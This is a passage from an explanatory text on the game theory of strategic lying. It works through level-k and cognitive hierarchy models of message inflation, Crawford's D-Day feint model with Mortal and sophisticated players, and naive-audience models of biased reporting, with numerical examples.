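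Wang and colleagues did a similar calculation for a "sophisticated" sender, who gives the best response to what the receivers in their laboratory actually did. With a bias of 1, her messages in the five states are 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the same as the L2 sender's. With a bias of 2, she says "5" every time. In both cases, the L1 lie was smaller than the most profitable lie against those receivers.

### The cognitive hierarchy version

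In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player responds to a mix of all lower levels. The sender does the same calculation as for a mixed population, but uses the mix of levels she believes she faces.

Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a default for the Poisson average. The share of players at level *k* is then *e*^(−1.5) × 1.5^*k*/*k*!, which is 1.5/*k* times the share at the level below. Levels 0 to 3 are in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 1.125 : 0.5625. They argue that shares should drop off this way because each further step of reasoning puts more strain on working memory.

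Because each player responds only to lower levels, the numbering here has to be the usual one, in which L1 receivers are believers. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the first few levels work out as follows:

- The L1 sender faces only L0 receivers, who believe her, so she adds *b*. The L1 receiver faces only honest senders, so he believes the message.
- The L2 sender faces L0 and L1 receivers. Both believe her, so she also adds *b*.
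- The L2 receiver thinks that 1/2.5 = 40% of senders are honest and that 60% add *b*. The average inflation is 0.6*b*, and he subtracts that.
- The L3 sender thinks that 28% of receivers are L0, 41% are L1 and 31% are L2. Only the L2 receivers discount, so the average discount is 0.31 × 0.6*b*, or about 0.19*b*. She adds 1.19*b*.

The next table continues the calculation and compares it with a level-k model that uses the same numbering.

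| Level | Cognitive hierarchy: sender adds | Cognitive hierarchy: receiver subtracts | Level-k: sender adds | Level-k: receiver subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | *b* | 0 | *b* | 0 |
| 2 | *b* | 0.60*b* | *b* | *b* |
| 3 | 1.19*b* | 0.72*b* | 2*b* | *b* |
| 4 | 1.26*b* | 0.79*b* | 2*b* | 2*b* |
| 5 | 1.28*b* | 0.81*b* | 3*b* | 2*b* |

In the level-k model, an L3 sender thinks that every receiver subtracts *b*, and she makes up for all of it. In the cognitive hierarchy, she thinks that 69% of receivers believe her, so a full correction would overshoot with them. Senders at every higher level still take these believers into account. Each new level adds receivers who are more suspicious, but in shrinking numbers, so inflation levels off at about 1.29*b* as the sender's level rises. A sender who knew the whole population's discounts would choose the same amount, because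 the average discount is 0.29*b*.

The average of 1.5 is disputed. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2012) combined nine sets of experimental data and put it between 0.51 and 0.59, with 99% confidence. Camerer and colleagues themselves mention averages below 1 in unpublished results from signaling games, in which one player's choice can reveal private information. They suggest that working out what a signal reveals takes up memory that players could otherwise use for further steps of reasoning.

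With an average of 0.55, the L2 receiver subtracts 0.35*b* and the L3 sender adds 1.03*b*, so the dispute over the average makes little difference to the size of the lie. It makes more difference to the number of believers, since levels 0 and 1 together make up 56% of receivers if the average is 1.5 and 89% if it is 0.55. But Wright and Leyton-Brown's games had no messages, and L0 players in their models choose at random, so it is a further assumption that the same share of people would believe what they read.

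The discount of 0.6*b* also depends on squared losses, which make the average the receiver's best guess. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, losses grew with the distance raised to the power 1.4. Large errors then matter relatively less, so a receiver with the same 40–60 beliefs would move closer to the more likely state and subtract about 0.73*b*.

When states are whole numbers, a receiver may discount some messages but not others. In the five-state game with *b* = 1, an L2 receiver who hears "4" thinks the state is 3 with probability 60%, so he chooses 3. He discounts "2" and "3" in the same way. But "5" could come from an honest sender in state 5, or from an L1 sender in state 4 or 5. These cases have weights 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, so state 5 has probability 1.0/1.6 = 62.5%, and he takes "5" at face value.

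### Three mistakes in one example

The usual errors in this analysis are mixing up the numbering of levels, assuming that a bigger lie is better, and forgetting the ends of the scale. They can easily occur together. Suppose a study of the five-state game with *b* = 1 reports that 70% of receivers are L1 and 30% are L2. An analyst wants to know what a sender should say when the state is 1, which makes the sender's ideal action 2.

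The study uses the usual numbering, so the L1 receivers believe the message and the L2 receivers subtract 1. Without checking this, the analyst assumes that L1 receivers subtract 1 and L2 receivers subtract 2. That makes the average discount 1.3 and the best overstatement 2.3. He rounds this up to 3, thinking that a slightly larger overstatement will do no harm, and concludes that the sender should say "4". The L1 receivers then choose 4 and the L2 receivers choose 3, so she loses 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. If she had said "1", everyone would have chosen 1 and she would have lost 1.

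The true average discount is 0.3, so the best overstatement is 1.3, which rounds to 1. If she says "2", the believers choose 2 and the others choose 1, and her average loss is 0.3. If she said "3", her average loss would be 0.7.

Even with the right discounts, the analyst could still misjudge whether the lie is worthwhile, because the formula ignores the fact that the scale has no 0. A discounter who hears an honest "1" chooses 1, so honesty loses the sender 1, and saying "2" instead gains her 0.7. Under the formula, the discounter would choose 0, for a loss of 4. Honesty would then lose her 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 on average, and saying "2" would gain her 1.6. If lying carries a penalty of 1, an analyst using the formula would predict that she lies, when she actually does better by telling the truth.

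## Add strategic players on both sides: Crawford's model of the D-Day feint

A sender who faces a fixed mix of believers and sceptics only has to work out which lie benefits her most. Her problem is harder if some receivers know what kinds of sender exist and can predict and respond to what a clever one would do. It isn't obvious that lying still helps her then, or that a receiver who reasons this well could ever act on a lie. Crawford studied these questions with a model of the Allied invasion of France in June 1944. He presented it in 2001 and published the full version in 2003.

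### The attack game

The Allies are the sender and can attack either Calais or Normandy. The Germans are the receiver and can defend only one of them. The Allies first announce a target, which is cheap talk about their own plan, as in the Stag Hunt. Then both sides choose at the same time where to attack or defend.

Calais is closer to England, so an attack there is worth more if it is undefended. In Crawford's version, the sender wins 1 if she attacks an undefended Normandy and *a* > 1 if she attacks an undefended Calais. She wins nothing at a defended site, and the receiver loses whatever she wins.

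| | Receiver defends Calais | Receiver defends Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Sender attacks Calais | 0, 0 | *a*, −*a* |
| Sender attacks Normandy | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If everyone is fully strategic, the receiver ignores the message, as in any zero-sum game, and both sides randomize. Suppose the receiver defends Normandy with probability *q*. Attacking Calais earns the sender *aq* and attacking Normandy earns her 1 − *q*. The two payoffs are equal when *q* = 1/(1 + *a*), and both are then *a*/(1 + *a*). Likewise, the receiver is indifferent only if the sender attacks Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*). If *a* is 1.4, she attacks Calais 42% of the time, he defends it 58% of the time, and she earns 0.58 on average.

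In equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais, the better target, less than half the time, because if they attacked it any more often, the Germans would do best to defend it every time. Crawford (2005), in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, expects most people to find this counterintuitive. Equilibrium gives the Allies a reason to prefer Normandy, but no reason to build a fake army opposite Calais, because the Germans would ignore it.

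### A feint that costs something

Feints make sense in equilibrium if the attacker gives up enough to make them. Hendricks and McAfee's *Feints* (2006) describes an attacker who divides a fixed force between two places, one of which matters more to him. The defender gets an imperfect signal of where the larger part is going, then divides his own force. Any troops the attacker uses to mislead the defender are missing from the more important battle.

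The size of the feint depends on how good the signal is. If it is poor, the attacker always diverts a small part of his force. The signal is still right more often than wrong, so the defender is right to lean towards the place it indicates. If the signal is good, a small feint has little effect, and the defender would see through a large one if he could predict it. The attacker therefore randomizes between sending everything to the real target and sending more than half of his force to the other place.

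If only one battle matters, the attacker's payoff is the amount by which his force there exceeds the defender's, as a share of one side's total. His payoff approaches 0.5 when the signal is almost worthless. It falls to 0 when the chance that the signal points to a place equals the share of his force there. It rises again to 0.25 when the signal is almost perfect, because he can then produce a false signal by diverting just over half his force.

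Crawford had three objections to an earlier version of this model. He thought faking an army cost so little that it was closer to cheap talk than to a large diversion of troops. He also objected that the model ignored the difference between the two sites, so it couldn't explain why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais. Finally, he doubted that two sides in a one-off battle would reach an equilibrium that depends on a delicate balance of randomized strategies.

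The complaint about cost is only partly right, because Hendricks and McAfee mention real maneuvers and two bombs dropped on Calais for every one dropped on Normandy, along with the fake army. They also report that their results didn't change qualitatively when they let the payoffs differ between the sites. But their attacker still chooses the site at random, so the model doesn't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy rather than the reverse.

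### Liars, truth-tellers, believers and inverters

Crawford keeps the message free and changes the players instead. Some of them, whom he calls Mortal, follow level-k rules. The rest are Sophisticated.

The levels work as they do in the reporting game, except that with only two sites a receiver can't partly discount a message. He either believes it or inverts it by expecting the attack at the site the sender didn't name. Crawford labels the senders W for "wily" and the receivers S for "skeptical".

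| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | W0 tells the truth | S0 believes the message |
| 1 | W1 expects S0, so she lies | S1 expects W1, so he inverts the message |
| 2 | W2 expects S1, so she tells the truth | S2 expects W2, so he believes the message |
| 3 | W3 expects S2, so she lies | S3 expects W3, so he inverts the message |

The pattern repeats, so Crawford can group all Mortal senders into liars and truth-tellers, and all Mortal receivers into believers and inverters. Some believers are suspicious. An S2 receiver believes "Calais" because he thinks the sender is telling the truth in the hope that he will invert it. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013), a survey, describes the model as having no real level-0 players. But it uses the other numbering, in which a receiver who believes the message because he expects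 an honest sender is L1, so the believers can also include credulous receivers.

All the Mortal senders attack Calais. Each one from W1 up is certain that her message will fool the receiver, so she goes for the prize of *a* instead of 1. Liars say "Normandy" and truth-tellers say "Calais", but the attack comes in the same place. (W0 has no such plan, but Crawford groups her with the other truth-tellers.)

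### What sophisticated players change

A sophisticated player knows the payoffs and the share of each type in both populations, but not the opponent's type. Because the Mortals' behavior is fixed, the model reduces to a game between a sophisticated sender and a sophisticated receiver, each of whom might be facing a Mortal instead.

This game is no longer zero-sum. If the sophisticated sender finds a better way to fool believers, she gains without lowering the sophisticated receiver's payoff. He can likewise protect himself better against liars without lowering her payoff.

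The messages also stop being cheap talk, because they affect her payoff directly. Suppose she is going to attack Normandy and every sophisticated receiver will defend Calais whatever she says. Believers will also defend Calais if she announces "Calais", and inverters will if she announces "Normandy", so she should choose whichever message fools more Mortals.

The sophisticated receiver uses the message "Calais" to work out which types of sender he might be facing, rather than reading it as a statement about Calais. He can do this because truth-tellers always send that message and liars never do.

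### When the feint pays

Suppose that sophisticated receivers always defend Calais, an assumption that needs checking afterwards. The sophisticated sender then has four options:

| Announces | Attacks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | believers + sophisticated receivers |
| Normandy | Calais | *a* × believers |
| Normandy | Normandy | inverters + sophisticated receivers |
| Calais | Calais | *a* × inverters |

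Here "believers" means their share of all receivers, and so on. If believers outnumber inverters, one of the two lies is best. Attacking Calais wins more from each believer, but attacking Normandy also catches the sophisticated receivers in the wrong place. Because the three shares add up to 1, the feint at Calais is better when

*a* × believers + inverters < 1.

It remains to check that sophisticated receivers are right to defend Calais. If one of them hears "Normandy", he knows that the sender is a liar who will attack Calais. If he hears "Calais", she could be a truth-teller who will attack Calais or a sophisticated sender who will attack Normandy. Leaving Calais open to the truth-teller costs him *a*, and leaving Normandy open to the sophisticated sender costs him 1. He therefore defends Calais when

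sophisticated senders < *a* × truth-tellers.

If both conditions hold, the sophisticated sender says "Calais" and attacks Normandy, and the sophisticated receiver defends Calais. If only the second fails, both sophisticated players randomize, because the other could exploit a predictable choice. If the first fails, so that *a* × believers + inverters is above 1, the sophisticated sender feints at Normandy and attacks Calais. The second condition then doesn't matter, because every sender attacks Calais. When inverters outnumber believers, the same results hold with the two messages swapped.

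Crawford calls the attack on Calais "reverse Fortitude", after Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception plan. His later summaries leave out this case. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* says that without randomizing, sophisticated Allies must feint at Calais and attack Normandy. This isn't true if believers are common enough. If every receiver believed the message, the Allies could feint at Normandy and attack an undefended Calais every time. With *a* = 1.4, 75% believers and 5% inverters, the feint at Normandy earns 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05, and the feint at Calais earns 0.95.

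Crawford considers such large shares of believers less realistic. He takes *a* = 1.4 and assumes three believers for every inverter and three liars for every truth-teller. The feint at Calais then requires that believers make up less than 58% of receivers and sophisticated senders less than 26% of senders.

Neither side has to randomize in this equilibrium, which partly answers Crawford's doubt about delicate mixed strategies. Sophisticated players can find their strategies in at most three rounds of ruling out bad choices. They have to know roughly how common each type of player is, but Crawford argues that people could learn this from similar conflicts.

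### A worked case

Keep *a* at 1.4, and suppose that the populations are:

- receivers: 45% believers, 15% inverters, 40% sophisticated
- senders: 60% liars, 20% truth-tellers, 20% sophisticated

Believers outnumber inverters. The first condition holds because 1.4 × 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.78, which is less than 1. The second holds because 0.20 is less than 1.4 × 0.20 = 0.28. The sophisticated sender therefore says "Calais" and attacks Normandy.

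| Type | What happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated sender | Wins 1 from believers and sophisticated receivers | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |
| Liar | Wins 1.4 from believers | 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63 |
| Truth-teller | Wins 1.4 from inverters | 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21 |
| Believer | Loses 1.4 to liars and 1 to sophisticated senders | −(0.84 + 0.20) = −1.04 |
| Inverter | Loses 1.4 to truth-tellers | −1.4 × 0.20 = −0.28 |
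| Sophisticated receiver | Loses 1 to sophisticated senders | −0.20 |

Liars and truth-tellers both expect to win 1.4 every time. Believers lose the most by far. Because most senders here are liars, inverters do almost as well as sophisticated receivers, although they understand much less.

The average sender earns 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.59, hardly more than the 0.58 she would earn if everyone were sophisticated. So in this example the Mortals' mistakes barely help senders as a group, and mostly affect which senders win and which receivers lose.

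The sophisticated receiver can predict all of this, but he still leaves Normandy open. When he hears "Calais", he knows the attack is equally likely to come at Calais or Normandy. He loses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average if he defends Calais, and 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 if he defends Normandy. He accepts losing to the sophisticated senders because he would lose more to the truth-tellers if he defended Normandy.

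Whether this counts as fooling the receiver depends on the definition. Hendricks and McAfee say that Crawford's sophisticated sender sometimes fools the sophisticated receiver, while Crawford says that rational players are not fooled. The receiver defends the wrong place, but his beliefs are as accurate as they could be given what he has heard. By Sobel's definition, the lie doesn't deceive him, because the truth would have left him with less accurate beliefs. If the sender had truthfully said "Normandy", he would have taken her for a liar and been certain that she would attack Calais. After her lie, he thinks there is only a 50% chance that she will attack Calais. The same lie does deceive a believer, who would have defended Normandy if she had announced it.

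### How sophisticated players protect the others

The sophisticated sender's advantage depends on sophisticated senders being rare. Suppose they rise from 20% to 30% of senders and liars fall from 60% to 50%. Of the senders who say "Calais", 60% now plan to attack Normandy. A sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" expects to lose 0.60 if he defends Calais and only 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 if he defends Normandy, so he would rather defend Normandy. But if all sophisticated receivers did that, the feint would fool only the believers and earn 0.45. The sender would then do better to announce Normandy and attack Calais, which would earn 0.63.

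In equilibrium, sophisticated receivers who hear "Calais" defend Calais 45% of the time. Sophisticated senders use the Calais feint 93% of the time and otherwise do what liars do. Both plans earn them 0.63, so they no longer do better than liars.

If sophisticated senders are more common still, they can cancel out the Mortals' mistakes completely. Imagine 120 senders, of whom 30 are liars, 20 are truth-tellers and 70 are sophisticated. All 70 attack Normandy, but 42 of them announce Normandy and 28 announce Calais:

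| Message | Will attack Calais | Will attack Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | 20 | 28 |
| "Normandy" | 30 | 42 |

After either message, 42% of senders attack Calais, the same proportion as in the game without Mortals, so the message gives no information about the target. A believer loses 1.4 × 30/72 = 0.58 on average after hearing "Normandy" and 28/48 = 0.58 after hearing "Calais", and an inverter loses the same amount. Sophisticated receivers also randomize, so that every plan is worth 0.58 to the sender, provided that neither believers nor inverters are more than 42% of receivers.

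Crawford concludes that when sophisticated players are common on both sides, everyone gets the payoff that standard theory predicts. His table of equilibria implies that this can happen once sophisticated senders exceed *a* × truth-tellers, but that condition is not sufficient. Every Mortal sender attacks Calais, and the standard payoffs require that at most 1/(1 + *a*) of all attacks go there, so Mortals can make up at most 42% of senders when *a* is 1.4. With more Mortals, an attack on Calais must still be too likely after some message, and some receivers will make mistakes that lower their payoffs.

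This protection doesn't help everyone. Compared with the worked case, believers lose 0.58 instead of 1.04, and truth-tellers earn 0.58 instead of 0.21. Inverters and sophisticated receivers are worse off, since they lost only 0.28 and 0.20 in the worked case. The sophisticated senders mix their messages because the receivers would exploit any pattern, not because they intend to protect anyone.

Crawford uses these payoffs to guess which types would survive over time. In the worked case, sophisticated players do better than Mortals in both roles, so their numbers should grow if people copy success. Sophisticated players would stop spreading once the population reached a mix in which all types earned the same, so Mortals would never die out.

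Crawford compares payoffs but doesn't model how types spread, so this is a conjecture. Other models make coexistence more plausible. *Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence* (Conlisk, 2001) studies a population whose members prey on one another and must spend resources to become better at it. In one example, "tricksters" and "suckers" coexist in the long run. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) also assumes that more sophisticated thinking takes resources, and lets players at higher levels completely deceive those below them.

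Crawford's end point would change if being sophisticated took any effort. If everyone earned 0.58 before subtracting that effort, Mortals would come out ahead. The population should then settle somewhat short of full protection, where sophisticated players still gain enough from exploiting the others to make up for their effort.

### Deceiving with a true message

In the *Three Kingdoms* story, Kongming's campfires truthfully show where he is waiting. He justifies them with the tactic of "letting weak points look weak and strong points look strong". Cao Cao is an inverter, so he takes the true message as false and walks into the ambush. On D-Day the message was false, and the Germans acted as if it were true.

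Crawford treats lying and misleading with the truth as the same kind of deception. A sophisticated sender cares only whether her message misleads the more common type of Mortal receiver, not whether it is true. Suppose the worked case had 45% inverters and 15% believers among receivers, and 60% truth-tellers and 20% liars among senders. A sophisticated sender would then say "Normandy" and attack Normandy, misleading the inverters with a true message, and still earn 0.85. The receiver's condition now compares sophisticated senders with *liars*, and it holds because the share of sophisticated senders, 0.20, is less than 1.4 times the share of liars, also 0.20.

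Crawford's other reason for pairing the two stories is that both senders won in the less valuable way. In his telling, Kongming catches Cao Cao on the awful Huarong Road but would rather have caught him on the easy Main Road. If Kongming had lit fires on the Main Road and waited there, an inverter would have come to him.

Crawford's payoffs for the story make Kongming's choice harder to explain than the D-Day feint. Kongming gains 2 from a capture and 1 from taking the Main Road, whether or not he catches anyone. Suppose sophisticated fugitives take the Huarong Road because they expect most pursuers to be on the easier one. If Kongming lights fires and waits on the Huarong Road, he earns an average of 2 × (share of inverters + share of sophisticated fugitives). If he lights fires and waits on the Main Road, he catches only the inverters and earns an average of 1 + 2 × (share of inverters).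 The Huarong Road is better only if more than half of fugitives are sophisticated. With 45% inverters and 40% sophisticated fugitives, it earns him 1.7, compared with 1.9 for the Main Road.

Crawford points out that fiction has the advantage of showing what each side was thinking. But a novelist chooses both the thoughts and the outcome, so the story can only illustrate the model.

### How well the model fits D-Day

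Hendricks and McAfee report that the Allies invented an army group under General Patton for Operation Fortitude. They placed inflatable tanks near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary, sent large amounts of coded radio traffic, and fed false information to known enemy agents. The German high command believed the Normandy landing was a diversion, and nineteen divisions stayed at Calais after the landing began.

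As the model predicts, the Allies feinted at the better site and attacked the worse one while the Germans guarded the better one. Without Mortals, equilibrium makes an attack on Normandy somewhat more likely than not, but it can't explain the feint.

The German response is weaker evidence, because believers and sophisticated receivers both defend Calais after hearing "Calais". The Germans might also have defended it without any message. According to Hendricks and McAfee, the Germans knew that the route from Dover to Calais was the natural one, with the shortest supply lines and plenty of roads. In a level-k model without messages, L1 and L2 defenders choose Calais, just as the pursuers in *The Far Pavilions* ride south, and an attacker who expects this goes to Normandy. In Crawford's model, sophisticated Germans defend Calais whatever message they receive. In the worked case, the attack on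 Normandy would still have earned 0.55 if announced, so the false message adds 0.30.

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* suggests that the Allies were L2 and the Germans L1 or possibly L4, using the numbering in which L1 receivers are believers. But an L2 sender in Crawford's model would have announced Normandy and attacked Calais, and only a sophisticated sender does what the Allies did. The survey also says that sophisticated players are rare in experiments but presumably more common elsewhere. If military staffs are often sophisticated, their share could exceed the 26% at which the predictable feint breaks down in Crawford's example.

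Crawford admits that the history was much more complex than his model. In the model, for instance, both sides choose only once, at the same time, so it can't explain why the Germans kept waiting for a second invasion after the first had begun.

The model also relies heavily on every Mortal sender attacking Calais, because their attacks make Calais worth defending. A Mortal sender still prefers Calais if she is unsure whether receivers believe or invert her message. If she expects to fool a share *p* of them and the rest to defend the site she attacks, she earns *ap* by attacking Calais and *p* by attacking Normandy.

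Her choice can change if she suspects some receivers will defend Calais whatever she says. Suppose she thinks a share *p* of receivers believe her and the rest always defend Calais. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais earns her *ap* on average, while announcing Calais and attacking Normandy earns her 1. With *a* = 1.4, she prefers to attack Normandy unless she expects more than about 71% of receivers to believe her.

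Such a sender would act just like a sophisticated one, even without knowing the share of each type. In the worked case, if one liar in six reasoned this way, 30% of senders would say "Calais" and attack Normandy. That is above the 28% limit, so sophisticated receivers would no longer leave Normandy open every time they heard "Calais".

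## Add strategic receivers to the reporting game: why messages inflate

In the D-Day game there are only two places to defend, so a receiver who doubts the message can only invert it. In the reporting game he can subtract exactly as much as he thinks the sender added. She can then add more, and it isn't obvious where this stops. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) and *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) found that naive receivers can stop this escalation.

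In their model, the receiver is naive with probability α, in which case he chooses *a* = *m*. Otherwise he is strategic, meaning he knows the sender's strategy and correctly works out what each message implies about the state. The sender knows α but not which kind of receiver she faces. The payoffs are the squared distances used so far, and at first the state and the message can be any number.

### Deriving the size of the lie

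Suppose that strategic receivers take the message *m* to mean that the state is *r*(*m*). In state *s*, the sender's expected loss is

(1 − α)(*r*(*m*) − *s* − *b*)² + α(*m* − *s* − *b*)².

At her best message, the slope of this loss is zero. Differentiating with respect to *m* and dividing by 2 gives

(1 − α)(*r*(*m*) − *s* − *b*)*r*′(*m*) + α(*m* − *s* − *b*) = 0,

where *r*′(*m*) is how fast the strategic receiver's estimate rises with the message. In equilibrium he reads the message correctly, so *r*(*m*) = *s* and the first bracket is −*b*. If she overstates by the same amount *x* in every state, his estimate rises one for one with the message, so *r*′(*m*) = 1. The condition becomes

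α(*x* − *b*) = (1 − α)*b*, so *x* = *b*/α.

She therefore reports *m* = *s* + *b*/α, and strategic receivers subtract *b*/α and recover the true state. To check that she can't do better, suppose she adds a further *d*. Her expected loss is then

(1 − α)(*d* − *b*)² + α(*b*/α − *b* + *d*)² = *b*²(1 − α)/α + *d*².

Any departure from the formula, up or down, costs her *d*².

The earlier rule for receivers with different discounts gives the same answer. Naive receivers subtract nothing and strategic receivers subtract *b*/α, so the average discount is (1 − α)*b*/α. Adding *b* to that gives *b*/α. The difference is that the discounts used to be fixed, and now they depend on what the sender does. (If the two sides repeatedly adjust to each other, they end up at the same place.)

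### Why fewer believers mean bigger lies

If *b* = 1, α = 0.5 and the state is 5, the sender wants an action of 6 and says "7". A strategic receiver chooses 5, which is 1 too low for her, and a naive one chooses 7, which is 1 too high. If she said "8", the strategic receiver would choose 6, exactly what she wants, but the naive one would choose 8, and her average loss would rise from 1 to 2.

Strategic receivers always choose an action below the sender's ideal, so she has a reason to inflate her message a little more. She stops only because she has already pushed naive receivers past her ideal, and inflating further would push them even further from it. When naive receivers are rare, each one has to be badly misled before this harm outweighs the gain from strategic receivers. With α = 0.1, she says "15" in state 5, and a naive receiver's action is 9 above her ideal.

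| Share of naive receivers (α) | Sender adds | Naive receiver's loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 9 |

The figures are for *b* = 1, and strategic receivers lose nothing in any row.

In this model, the sender lies least when everyone believes her, so greater inflation is a sign of a less gullible audience. This result depends on sceptics who know her strategy. If the sceptics ignore the message, her best lie is *b* however few believers there are. In the cognitive hierarchy example, where 56% of receivers believed the message and the others discounted it only partly, inflation levelled off at about 1.29*b*. If those others had been strategic, it would have been about 1.8*b*.

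Kartik and colleagues point out that the sender will inflate her message as long as she thinks the receiver might be naive, even if she is wrong. They also allow for partly naive receivers, who discount the message by a fixed rule. Discounting doesn't help these receivers, because the sender offsets it. For example, she adds 3 more if they subtract 3, and doubles her message if they halve it. As long as the scale is long enough, these receivers end up believing that the state is *s* + *b*/α, the same as if they hadn't discounted at all.

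If the state can't be below 0, the formula changes slightly for states near 0. Kartik and colleagues focus on the equilibrium in which a sender whose state is 0 overstates by only *b*, and inflation climbs towards *b*/α as the state rises. With *b* = 1 and α = 0.5, inflation is 1 at a state of 0 and 1.9 at a state of 1.4.

A cost of lying can limit inflation in the same way as naive receivers do. In *Truth and Deception*, inflation similarly grows without bound as that cost shrinks towards zero.

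### When the sender would rather be bound to honesty

The sender's average loss is *b*²(1 − α)/α, the sum of (1 − α)*b*² from strategic receivers and α(*b*/α − *b*)² from naive ones. If she could commit to telling the truth, and every receiver knew it, they would all choose *s* and she would lose *b*². Her loss without this commitment is larger whenever α is below 1/2, because (1 − α)/α is then above 1. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it follows from their formula by simple arithmetic.

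So a sender who faces mostly strategic receivers would gain from a binding promise of honesty. With *b* = 1 and α = 0.1, the promise would cut her loss from 9 to 1. But if 80% of receivers are naive, she loses only 0.25 by lying and would refuse the promise.

She can't get the benefit just by telling the truth. At α = 0.1, strategic receivers would still subtract 10 from an honest report, and her average loss would be 109.

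### One client or a whole market

These losses assume that the sender faces one receiver at a time, so that an action too high for her and an action too low for her both hurt. Kartik and colleagues also consider a sender who cares only about the average action, as an analyst might who wants a certain total demand for a stock. Her loss is then

((1 − α)*r*(*m*) + α*m* − *s* − *b*)².

If strategic receivers correctly infer *s*, she can make this zero by choosing *m* = *s* + *b*/α, the same message as before. With *b* = 1, α = 0.1 and a state of 5, she sends 15. Nine in ten investors choose 5 and the rest choose 15, so the average is 6, which is what she wants. If she sent the same message to a single client with the same chance of being naive, her expected loss would be 9.

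The investors fare the same in both cases, but the sender's incentive to reform is very different. In the market, she gets her ideal outcome however few believers there are, so promising honesty would only lower her payoff, by *b*².

Kartik and colleagues use this reasoning to defend rules that separate a bank's research from its investment banking. Such rules are hard to justify in the standard model because the conflict of interest only makes the firm's reports less informative, so the firm should want to remove it voluntarily. If some investors are naive, however, the firm can profit from deceiving them and may keep the conflict. Mandatory separation would protect naive investors, and sophisticated investors would lose nothing because they could decode the reports anyway.

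The case for making the separation compulsory is strongest in the market version. A firm that dealt with clients one at a time, and knew that most of them were strategic, would lose less with honest research than with inflated research, so it might adopt the separation voluntarily. Published ratings like Merrill Lynch's go to everybody at once, so they look more like the market version.

### What a ceiling does

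The formula fails for high states if messages are capped. Suppose the state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *U*, and no message above *U* is allowed. With *U* = 25, *b* = 1 and α = 0.5, the sender in state 24 would have to say "26". Ottaviani and Squintani note the odd result that full revelation breaks down because she can no longer mislead naive receivers enough. If those receivers would believe a number above *U*, she could still reveal every state.

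They construct an equilibrium in which the sender follows the formula in low states and sends a message at or very near the ceiling in high ones. In the example, she switches at 22.6. If she says "24.6" in that state, each kind of receiver chooses an action 1 away from her ideal of 23.6, so her average loss is 1. If she says "25", the naive receiver chooses 25, which gives her a loss of 1.96. The strategic receiver knows only that the state is between 22.6 and 25, so he chooses 23.8, which gives her a loss of 0.04. Her average loss is again 1, so she is indifferent between the two messages.

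The lowest message the sender uses in this equilibrium is *b*/α. That message has to fit on the scale, so the bias as a fraction of the scale, *b*/*U*, must be below α. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. When α is 0.5, the bunched states take up 2.4*b*, so some states are fully revealed only if *b*/*U* is below about 0.42. Ottaviani and Squintani's construction satisfies all of their conditions only for *b*/*U* up to about 0.28.

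### Can educating people backfire?

The table shows results from Ottaviani and Squintani's formulas for different shares of naive receivers, still with *U* = 25 and *b* = 1. The last three columns give average losses.

| α | States fully revealed | States bunched at the top | Strategic receivers | Naive receivers | All receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 24 | 24–25 | – | 0.97 | 0.97 |
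| 0.5 | 0 to 22.6 | 22.6–25 | 0.05 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 21 | 21–25 | 0.21 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 14.7 | 14.7–17.8 and 17.8–25 | 1.3 | 73 | 8.5 |

As naive receivers become rarer, the sender inflates more, hits the ceiling sooner and reveals fewer states. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching people about the sender's motives may reduce the information she transmits. Suppose a campaign cuts the naive share from 50% to 25%. The average loss among the people it reaches falls from 3.8 to 0.21. Everyone else loses more, especially those still naive, and the average loss over all receivers nearly doubles.

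At α = 0.1, the remaining believers would be better off ignoring every message and choosing 12.5, which would give them an average loss of 52. Believing the messages would be even worse for them without the ceiling, which limits how far the sender can mislead them in high states.

In the D-Day example, believers lost less once sophisticated senders became common. Here, the receivers become more sophisticated, and the remaining believers lose more as a result.

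Ottaviani and Squintani prefer to reduce the sender's bias, for example by cutting the ties between experts and the interest groups that sponsor them. Starting from *b* = 1 and α = 0.5, halving the naive share doubles the inflation from 2 to 4 and shortens the revealing range to 21. Halving the bias instead cuts the inflation to 1, extends the range to 23.8, and reduces the naive receivers' loss from 3.8 to about 1. When the scale has a ceiling, strategic receivers also gain slightly from a lower bias, and so from separating research from banking.

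### How much depends on the equilibrium

The argument against educating receivers depends on several conditions. One is that the scale has a ceiling. On an unlimited scale, strategic receivers learn the exact state for any α above zero, so having fewer naive receivers means bigger lies to those who remain but no loss of information. Another is that the sender notices the change. If she still thinks half her audience is naive, she keeps adding 2*b*, and the newly educated receivers gain without making anyone else worse off.

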